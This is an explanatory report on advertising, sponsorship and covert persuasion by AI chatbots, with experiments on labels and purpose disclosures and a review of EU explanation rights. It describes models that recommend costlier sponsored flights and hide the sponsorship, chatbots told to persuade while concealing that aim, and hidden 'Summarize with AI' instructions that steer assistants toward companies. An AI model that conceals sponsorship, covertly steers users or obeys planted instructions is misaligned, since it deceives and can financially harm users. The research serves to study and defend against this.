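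Most providers say they keep ads apart from answers. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which reviews the companies' documentation, ChatGPT may show ads below its responses to eligible users of the Free and Go plans. Microsoft describes the ads in Copilot as separate from the organic response. Google places ads above and below AI Overviews and, in some markets, within them. These ads draw on campaigns that advertisers already run on its other services. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot. It found that ChatGPT kept the ads below the response and separate from the generated text.

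A separate box makes the ad easier to recognise but does not reveal whether money affected the answer above it. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) asks whether a model might slant a political answer towards a party that had paid the company, or towards the views of the company's owners. The box also covers only ads the provider sells. An operator can still put a sponsor into the system prompt, as in the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues.

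### What models do with a sponsor

The models in those tests differed widely. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Wu and colleagues also varied the user's apparent wealth through details such as occupation. Across all 23 models, users who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for users who seemed poor.

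This might look considerate, since an extra $700 hurts a poor traveller more. When the researchers specified the user's wealth and the size of the commission, most models did respond more consistently to the cost to the user than to the commission. But models still recommended the more expensive flight in 21.4% of trials where the user could afford only the cheaper one, and in 31.5% where the user could afford neither. Some models also treated poorer users worse. For example, when a user had already chosen another airline, Llama 4 Maverick with step-by-step reasoning brought up the sponsored alternative with 53% of poorer users and 31% of richer ones. A funding disclosure would not reveal these patterns, because each user sees only one version of the advice.

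Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in the models' replies. On average, models hid the price in 21% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored alternative, far less often than they left out the sponsorship.

How often a model disclosed sponsorship was a poor guide to how strongly it favoured sponsors. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended sponsored flights less than most models and almost never described them more favourably than the user's own choice, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in at least 95% of replies that mentioned a sponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted sponsored flights most strongly, yet it left out the sponsorship in only 35% to 38% of such replies.

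Maier and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test with other models. Ten open-weight models concealed the sponsorship 72% of the time. The first attempt had put concealment at only 3%, because the AI judge that scored the replies also read the model's private reasoning and counted the words "Sponsoring Partners" there as disclosure, although the user never saw them. Users can avoid most sponsored recommendations by asking for a neutral comparison table, but they have to know to ask.

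### Do labels weaken a persuasive chatbot?

Salvi and colleagues tested whether a clear label changes what people choose. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models. A randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

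After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. They also reported whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and let participants reconsider whether to keep the book or take the dollar.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
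|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

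The detection score is the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias were given a zero. Most people scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias, but the books they named were usually sponsored.

The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels together, but the difference was not statistically significant. This does not prove that they had no effect. Based on the standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a one-point increase to a fall of about 12 points. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the two groups took part a few weeks apart. But even a 12-point fall would have left nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book, more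 than twice the chance rate.

The chatbots' methods may explain why. They added caveats to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, and wrote roughly 67 more words about each sponsored book. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot cast doubt on the alternatives or described them without enthusiasm. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. If it is causal, a label on the promoted book is in the wrong place, because it doesn't warn people that the criticism of a rival book is unfair.

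Unlike the human advisors in the coin-jar study, the models did not exaggerate more when a label was present. They used mostly the same tactics, although they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But the instruction to persuade stayed the same, so the experiment can't show what an operator would do if labels started to reduce sales. Hiding the persuasion lowered the sponsor's result by 20.5 points, far more than the label did, so a seller might willingly accept labels.

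The small drop after debriefing is harder to interpret. People who had seen labels throughout were as likely to give up their book as people who had seen none, which suggests that they learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. Most people who had kept their book still kept it after debriefing, though. Before debriefing, the groups did not differ significantly in how many people kept their book.

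People who chose the sponsored books may have had little reason to regret it, because the researchers picked those books at random and they were no worse on average than the others. Labels did little to stop the steering, but the experiment didn't test whether they help people reject advice that would hurt them. People might take a label more seriously when the recommendation is for a payday loan than when it is for a novel.

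An earlier study suggests that many people miss labels. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot with no ads, with unlabelled ads woven into its answers, or with the same kind of ads and a disclosure. Of those shown the disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when it included the disclosure. Few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. Disclosing ads within the conversation might therefore reach more people, if the chatbot has accurate information to give them.

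### Sponsors the provider may not know about

Labels depend on somebody knowing about the payment, and the provider often doesn't know when a slant comes from web pages written for generative engine optimization. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this optimization into two tasks. The first is to get the chatbot's search system to find the page, which the writer attempts by producing many versions that resemble likely user questions. The second is to get the model to rank the product highly once the page has been retrieved, for example by including statistics and sounding authoritative.

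Firms such as Profound and AirOps sell this as a service. Wen and colleagues describe how such firms repeatedly question live chatbots, track which pages the answers cite, and place new material on the sites the chatbots seem to cite most, such as Reddit. A payday lender could commission cheerful posts about catching up on two credit cards. If the budgeting chatbot cited one, the woman would see a link to what looked like another borrower's experience. The lender would have paid only the marketing firm, so neither the provider nor the operator would have a payment to disclose.

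This kind of optimization can be harmless, as when a company makes accurate information easier to find. But Wen and colleagues cite Microsoft's discovery of "Summarize with AI" links containing hidden instructions for assistants to recommend particular companies. They also cite a 2026 incident in China in which chatbots allegedly recommended products that were poor or did not exist.

Ads can also arrive through the tools that AI agents use. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for calling tools. A shopping tool might return ten products, including one that a seller paid to have listed, and the model then writes its answer from that list. The user sees the ad and its label only if the model includes them in the answer.

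Pouryousef and colleagues looked for such ads on 101,363 openly accessible tool servers in November 2026. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%, and collected 6,499 ads from the 226 that returned any. Only 9.3% of these ads had an explicit sponsored label. They also checked whether each ad named the advertiser, explained why it appeared, stated the commercial relationship and stood apart from unpaid results. Of the ads, 42.2% did none of these things and had no sponsored label. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination. The tools often adjusted their ads to the question, so adding words such as "buy online" brought up different paid links, but a tool's disclosures stayed the same.

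Such advertising is still rare, although the count excludes nearly 160,000 servers that require a login. Ordinary ad blockers would not help much, because the main public list of advertising addresses matched only 4.5% of the links.

### Labelling individual answers

Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools attach a label in a fixed format to each paid item, identifying it as sponsored, naming the advertiser, and stating the commercial relationship, why the item was selected and where the link leads. The app would display the label next to the item whatever the model wrote, so users would see that the item was sponsored even if the model failed to mention it, as most models did in the flight tests. The format has to be part of the shared standard because the companies running the tools insert many of the ads themselves, and rules that applied only to advertising networks would not cover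 those ads.

The label's weakness is that the tool's owner fills it in. Apps could catch some omissions by checking links for the codes that earn the owner a commission. This check would miss the lender's posts on Reddit, which need no such code. For cases like these, Wen and colleagues want disclosure to cover the whole answer, based on outside audits of what materially influenced it. An auditor could, for instance, ask the same question with and without a suspect page and see whether the recommendation changed.

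Both proposals need a threshold for when a label appears. Many honest product reviews contain links that earn a commission, so an app that labeled every answer that had any commercial connection might label most shopping advice. In the earlier example of 80 sound and 20 slanted recommendations, a user who was suspicious of all advice avoided 4 bad choices but lost 16 good ones. A label on every answer could have the same effect. If only the 20 slanted recommendations and 5 sound ones carried the label, the user would avoid the same 4 bad choices and lose 1 good one.

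Even this example may understate the problem with overlabelling, because it assumes that people keep reacting to a label they see on every answer. They may stop noticing it, and then it would protect nobody. If the label is narrow, users may take its absence as proof that nobody paid. For example, the budgeting app could label the loan that earns it a fee but not the lender's Reddit post, and the post might then look more trustworthy than before.

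## Does it help to tell people what the advisor is trying to achieve?

Most relevant experiments have tested telling people that the advisor is an AI, as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires, rather than telling them what it is trying to achieve. Knowing that the advisor is an AI has rarely changed how far people follow its advice.

### When people learn only that the advisor is an AI

Some of the first tests used language models that are now obsolete. In an experiment in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average 3.5. Before reporting, most of the 1,817 participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. Some of these texts came from other people and some from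 GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Some participants learned which source their text came from, while others learned only that the two sources were equally likely.

People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some were already lying. AI advice to lie raised the average to 4.59 among people who did not know its source and 4.61 among those who did. Human advice to lie had about the same effect, and advice to be honest had none. People who read the advice to lie also rated lying as more justifiable, whoever had written it. They may have wanted an excuse to lie, and it seems they accepted one from a machine. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) had found the same pattern in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, using the even older GPT-2.

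Those participants stood to gain money by following the advice. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested advice that carried no such reward. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed 1,851 Americans one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", and asked them to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a person can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path.

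The advice changed people's judgments in both versions, including when they knew it came from ChatGPT. Naming ChatGPT as the source may have slightly weakened the effect in the bridge version, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The researchers analysed only the 767 people who correctly identified the advisor and the advice, so the results describe attentive readers.

Of these readers, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67% thought other participants would have. Yet the judgments readers said they would have made without advice still leaned towards the answer they had read, which the researchers had assigned at random. This is a problem for any disclosure that relies on users to correct for a slant, because people who think the advice hasn't influenced them have no reason to correct for it. Ikeda (2024) followed up this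 work in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people much as an expert's did, although not on every kind of decision.

Identity labels made little difference to how persuasive political messages were either. In a 2024 experiment, reported in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was labeled as written by an "expert AI model", labeled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabeled. On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and the study was large enough that a true effect of more than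 about 2 points in either direction is unlikely. Calling the AI an expert may have offset some distrust, so a plainer label could have a different effect.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found a similar result for conversations with an AI. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another unsupported belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and it made no significant difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an "expert".

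Health may be an exception. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues recruited British and American participants who had negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. The participants debated the theory with an AI model, which was labelled as human for some of them. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew their partner was an AI and by about 13 among those who thought it was human. Those who knew also considered their partner less neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted the human label, which may have left the more trusting participants in that group. The experiment also had no unlabelled chatbot, so it measures how much less persuasive a chatbot is when it doesn't pretend to be human, not the effect of labelling something people already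 recognise as a chatbot.

Labels can also matter when the origin of something is hard to guess. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on social media posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. However, a person who opens a chatbot usually already knows that it is an AI.

### Why purpose might matter more than identity

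The persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994, suggests why an identity label does so little. According to the model, people learn from experience how advertisers, salespeople and campaigners try to influence them. When they recognise an attempt, they use this knowledge to resist it, for example by asking why the speaker chose a particular argument or what the speaker left out. If they don't recognise it, they may treat the same words as plain information.

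This implies that a disclosure works only if it reveals an intention that people had not already noticed. A caption on a car advertisement saying that the company wants to sell the car would be useless, because viewers already know that. The label "AI-generated" is also uninformative, because it doesn't reveal whether the AI is trying to persuade, inform or entertain.

People can recognise persuasion and still be persuaded. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed autumn. It still persuaded them far more than the covert campaign did. They may have noticed the intention only after hearing the arguments, or noticed it early and found the arguments convincing anyway. With purpose disclosure, people can at least learn of the intention before the conversation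 starts.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect, they recruited 1,500 British adults and assigned each person one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which an earlier study had found chatbots persuasive, so that there would be an effect to reduce. Participants rated the policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again.

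The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and had the same instructions for every participant. The instructions were to act as a canvasser who persuades with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that goal to the user. The model received no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments to that disclosure.

One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat, and a banner above and below the messages throughout. The third group's card had the same badge and the warning, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." This group also learned from the card which position the chatbot would argue for, that it would use facts and expert opinions, and that it was instructed not to admit it was trying to persuade them. The card quoted the opening of the chatbot's actual instructions, and this group's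 banner repeated the warning.

| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Correctly remembered the disclosure | | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label had almost no effect, even though nearly everyone who saw it remembered it. Nearly everyone without the label also knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the people who saw no disclosure falsely remembered seeing an AI label.

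Disclosing the instructions halved the shift. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that disclosure reduced it by 6.8 points after allowing for people's starting views, with a plausible range of 4.4 to 9.2. They estimate a reduction on all 60 policies. About a fifth of the people who saw the instructions did not remember them correctly, and the researchers estimate a larger reduction, about 8.6 points, among those who took them in.

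The third group behaved much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, they were more aware that the chatbot was trying to influence them, silently argued back more, and found the conversation more manipulative. They were not significantly angrier. They also didn't give up on the conversation, and wrote slightly more messages than people with no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0). However, everyone had to complete two rounds, and in ordinary life some people would close the chat as soon as they saw the warning.

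The disclosure also damaged the campaign's reputation. People who saw the instructions rated its methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, by about a third of a point on seven-point scales. The AI label alone had no such effect. An operator that relies on covert persuasion therefore has two reasons to resist disclosing its purpose, while an identity label does it little harm.

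The experiment cannot show which part of the card mattered, because the card disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instructions to conceal that goal all at once. The instructions to conceal may have mattered a great deal, since people have good reason to be wary of someone who plans to hide something from them. Some participants may also have resisted, or reported less change than they felt, because they took the card as a challenge not to be persuaded. The researchers tested only one model with one style of persuasion, and measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

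People might also get used to the warning. Participants saw it once, on a card that stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, but someone who uses a budgeting chatbot every day might stop reading it within a week.

A more basic problem is that the researchers wrote both the instructions and the disclosure, so they could ensure that the two matched. A real operator could describe its purpose as "helping you explore your options", whatever instructions it had given its chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that purpose disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Even a truthful disclosure would leave out any slant the operator did not know about. A dishonest operator could also tell its chatbot to argue harder to offset the warning, as some human advisors in the coin-jar study exaggerated more after a disclosure.

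### Why did labels on books do so much less?

In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the warning and "Sponsored" labels removed only about 14% of the chatbot's influence, measured by how far sponsored choices exceeded chance. The data are consistent with a reduction of up to 29%. By the same rough measure, disclosing the political chatbot's instructions removed about half of its influence, with a plausible range of 35% to 73%. The difference is therefore probably not just noise, although book choices and opinion changes are measured in different units.

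Two details count against the simplest explanation, that the book shoppers learned about money and the political participants learned about purpose. The shoppers' warning also told them that the chatbot would promote some products. And Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told all their participants that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so those who saw no disclosure apparently had a good clue about who was behind the chatbot, yet they still shifted by 12.6 points.

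How easily people could connect the disclosure to what they were reading probably mattered more. The political chatbot defended one position, so anyone who had read the card could suspect every argument it made. The book chatbot described several titles at a time, and part of its influence seems to have come from faint praise for the unsponsored ones. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge the chatbot's recommendations.

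Higher stakes are a less convincing explanation. The shoppers had only a book or a dollar at stake. The political participants had nothing at stake in their answers, and on average they rated the importance of their assigned policy at only about 43 out of 100. But they already had an opinion, so they could resist the chatbot by leaving a slider near where it had been. A shopper who distrusted the chatbot still had to choose a book, with little information except the chatbot's descriptions.

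Whether a warning appears to work also depends on the outcome measured. Suppose a shopper would have rated each of two books 60 out of 100, but the chatbot's pitch raises the sponsored one to 80. If a warning halves the effect of the pitch, the sponsored book still scores 70 and the shopper still picks it. Measuring the shopper's ratings would show a large effect of the warning, but measuring the shopper's choice would show none.

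These explanations are inferences from two experiments that differ in many ways. Researchers could test the explanations against each other by showing book shoppers the chatbot's full instructions, including any order to criticise rival titles.

The woman with the two overdue credit cards has something in common with each group. A purpose disclosure that mentioned payday lenders would be specific enough to make her suspicious when the chatbot recommends a payday loan. But she can't just keep her old opinion, because the cards are still overdue. Unless she hears about payment plans elsewhere, she may take the loan even though she distrusts the chatbot that suggested it.

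### Does purpose disclosure also weaken sound advice?

Halving a chatbot's influence helps only to the extent that the influence was undue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked 12,681 of the political chatbot's claims with an automated fact-checking system and rated 95.7% of them accurate, so the disclosure mainly reduced the effect of true statements. A chatbot can still mislead with true statements if it leaves out those that support the other side, and this one had instructions to argue for one side only. But since every participant talked to a one-sided chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the disclosure improved people's judgment or just made them more suspicious in general.

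Better evidence of a downside comes from an experiment in which the chatbot was correcting mistakes. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with GPT-4.1. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

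On a five-point scale, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest one, or 28% less. Among people who had held the belief firmly, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the strongest one. As in the British experiment, people who read this warning wrote more and argued more. They also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less afterward, so a warning about one advisor may make people less willing to listen to others.

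A warning of political bias attacks the advisor's character and appeals to party loyalty, whereas a purpose disclosure describes a particular instruction. Still, the experiment shows that people can respond to a warning by holding on to a mistake. A more general note, which mentioned bias that AI companies try to correct but named no party, reduced the effect of the corrections significantly less than the partisan warnings did. A mild disclosure may therefore only slightly reduce an honest advisor's influence, but it may also do little to protect people from a dishonest one.

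Labels that reveal much less than an advisor's goal can also make people doubt accurate content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubt headlines with this label even when the headlines are true or a human wrote them.

This drawback could matter most in public health. For example, a health agency might run a chatbot instructed to persuade hesitant parents to vaccinate their children. If disclosure halved the chatbot's effect, as it did for the British campaign, fewer parents would change their minds and some children would go unprotected. The agency might also lose some of the public's trust, which it would need in the next outbreak. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise this trade-off because they think chatbots could be an attractive way for governments to inform people and build support.

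The loss might be smaller for a health agency than for a political campaign, though. An honest agency would have no reason to tell its chatbot to hide its goal, so its card would leave out what may have been the most alarming line on the British one. Parents might also accept the goal more readily if they already knew that the agency recommended vaccination. But the agency most needs to reach people who distrust it, and Ballot and colleagues found that vaccine sceptics listened less to a partner they considered less neutral.

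The experiments cannot settle whether the lost influence counts as a harm, because that depends partly on what is wrong with manipulation. Someone who cares only about results would weigh the children protected against the bad decisions avoided, and might let the agency stay silent. But those who think people should be able to judge the advice they receive would object that the parents changed their minds only because they did not know what the chatbot was for.

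The drawbacks of disclosure also depend on which advisors have to disclose. If disclosure is voluntary, honest organisations will lose influence to competitors that keep quiet. A warning on every chatbot would have the same problems as a sponsored label on every answer. A narrower rule could apply only when a chatbot is instructed to move people towards a particular conclusion or product. It would cover the budgeting app's instruction about payday lenders and the agency's instruction to persuade parents, but not an instruction to answer questions about vaccines accurately. An agency could then avoid the warning by instructing its chatbot to answer accurately rather than to persuade.

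## Do people have a right to an explanation of AI advice?

In the European Union, people can usually demand an explanation when software makes an important decision about them, such as turning down their loan application. Someone who takes out a loan on a chatbot's advice usually cannot, because they made the decision themselves. The right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

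### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing of their personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

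Under Articles 13 to 15, organisations that make such decisions must tell people so when they collect the data, or soon afterwards if the data come from someone else. People can also ask for this information later. In each case they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to an account of the likely consequences.

The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights on their own.

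### The dispute over individual decisions

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of an individual decision. They distinguished explaining how a system works from explaining why it produced a particular result. For example, a lender might tell all applicants that its software considers income, debts and missed payments, without telling a rejected applicant that her two missed payments mattered most.

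Wachter and her colleagues thought that the GDPR required only a general explanation, and called this a "right to be informed". Article 22 lists human intervention and the right to contest a decision, but not explanation. An earlier draft had included explanation, so legislators seemed to have dropped it on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation collects data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 lets people ask afterwards, but it uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, so they thought it also required only a general explanation.

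Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that Articles 13 to 15 do create a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. In their view, information is meaningful only if it is useful to its recipient, who usually has no technical training. At a minimum, it should help that person exercise other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated, because an applicant who fully understands a lender's system and knows her own data can work out why it refused her.

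The two readings differ greatly for AI advisors. A general explanation of the budgeting chatbot might be only that it considers a user's income and debts. An explanation of one reply would have to include why a payday lender came first.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered who makes an automated decision before it considered what an explanation must contain. The first question arose in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders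 made the decisions.

If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would have had no duty to give OQ an explanation, and the lender would generally not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score, so it could not have explained it either. To close this gap, the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

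The ruling made it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else. It did not settle how much a score must influence that decision for Article 22 to apply. A score that a loan officer treats as one factor among several may not be covered.

### What the company must explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, but the score suggested her credit was very good and so could not explain the refusal.

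The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. This largely vindicated Selbst and Powles. The court reasoned, much as they had, that people cannot effectively contest a decision they don't understand. It used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so it did not have to treat the recital as a source of rights.

The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a form that lets the person understand which of their data it used. It cannot simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining.

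An expert appointed by a Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose much more, including the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year that she could use to check the result. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. For example, a company could tell an applicant that it would have accepted her with one fewer unpaid bill. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed these "counterfactual explanations" with Chris Russell in 2017.

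The words "actually applied" mean the law requires a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it described to CK.

A company that claims its explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. This procedure would suit system prompts, because a regulator could read the prompt and decide how much of it the user should learn.

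In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening these rules. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may make solely automated decisions, and would let them rely on the contract exception even if a human could have decided instead. It would also let companies refuse a request for access if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. A lender might use this against a customer who wants evidence for a lawsuit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not include these changes.

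### Does Article 86 of the AI Act add anything yet?

The AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask an organisation, such as a bank, to explain a decision it made about them on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation, called the deployer, must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

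Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, education, and life and health insurance. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so its main advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR is that it also applies if a human made the decision with the AI's help. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that Article 86 matters only when the GDPR gives the person no explanation.

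The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) points out that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions on how to comply. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. This is close to the standard the CJEU set for the GDPR.

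It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It formally took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Omnibus did not postpone it. But the Omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, so only the delay to 2027 could affect it. That delay may matter because the postponed rules include Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk.

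A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. A refused applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The bank's argument seems somewhat stronger, because Article 6 exempts some systems on the list that pose no significant risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply that exemption before Article 6 takes effect.

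Even if the applicant is right, she may not know she can ask, because the postponed rules include the deployer's duty to tell people when it uses a high-risk system on them. She may also struggle to find a regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that only five countries had given the Commission a final contact point for their supervisory authorities, and three more a provisional one.

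Older systems might be exempt from the duty to explain for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that companies can keep supplying a type of high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the new rules apply, without additional obligations, until its design changes significantly. If this exemption extends to Article 86, a bank could avoid the duty for years by keeping its old scoring system. For now, the GDPR is the more dependable basis for getting an explanation.

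### Why advice falls outside these rights

The woman with two overdue credit cards has trouble meeting the conditions of Article 22, as a comparison with the borrower in the SCHUFA case shows.

| Condition in Article 22 | Borrower refused because of a score | Woman persuaded to take a payday loan |
|---|---|---|
| There is a decision about the person | Yes, because the score nearly always settles the bank's answer | Doubtful, because the chatbot recommends and she applies |
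| Software alone produces it | Yes, SCHUFA's software calculates the score | Software writes the advice, but she makes the choice |
| It has a legal or similarly significant effect | Yes, she cannot get the loan | The loan has a large effect, but only because she agreed to it |

As a result, she can demand an explanation if the payday lender's software turns her down. But if it accepts her, she has no clear right to learn why the chatbot directed her to that lender, even though the loan may harm her more than a refusal would.

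Article 86 has the same limit. Annex III includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote, so the EU regards some persuasion as high-risk. But a voter persuaded by such a system cannot use Article 86, because the voter, not the deployer, makes the decision.

There is a reasonable argument for treating advice differently from decisions. A refused borrower can do nothing about the bank's decision without knowing the reasons for it, while a chatbot's user can ignore the advice or ask someone else. Requiring a legally adequate explanation for every restaurant recommendation would also be expensive and mostly pointless. But the argument depends on people being able to judge the advice for themselves, and undue influence bypasses that judgment.

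### Ways around the gap

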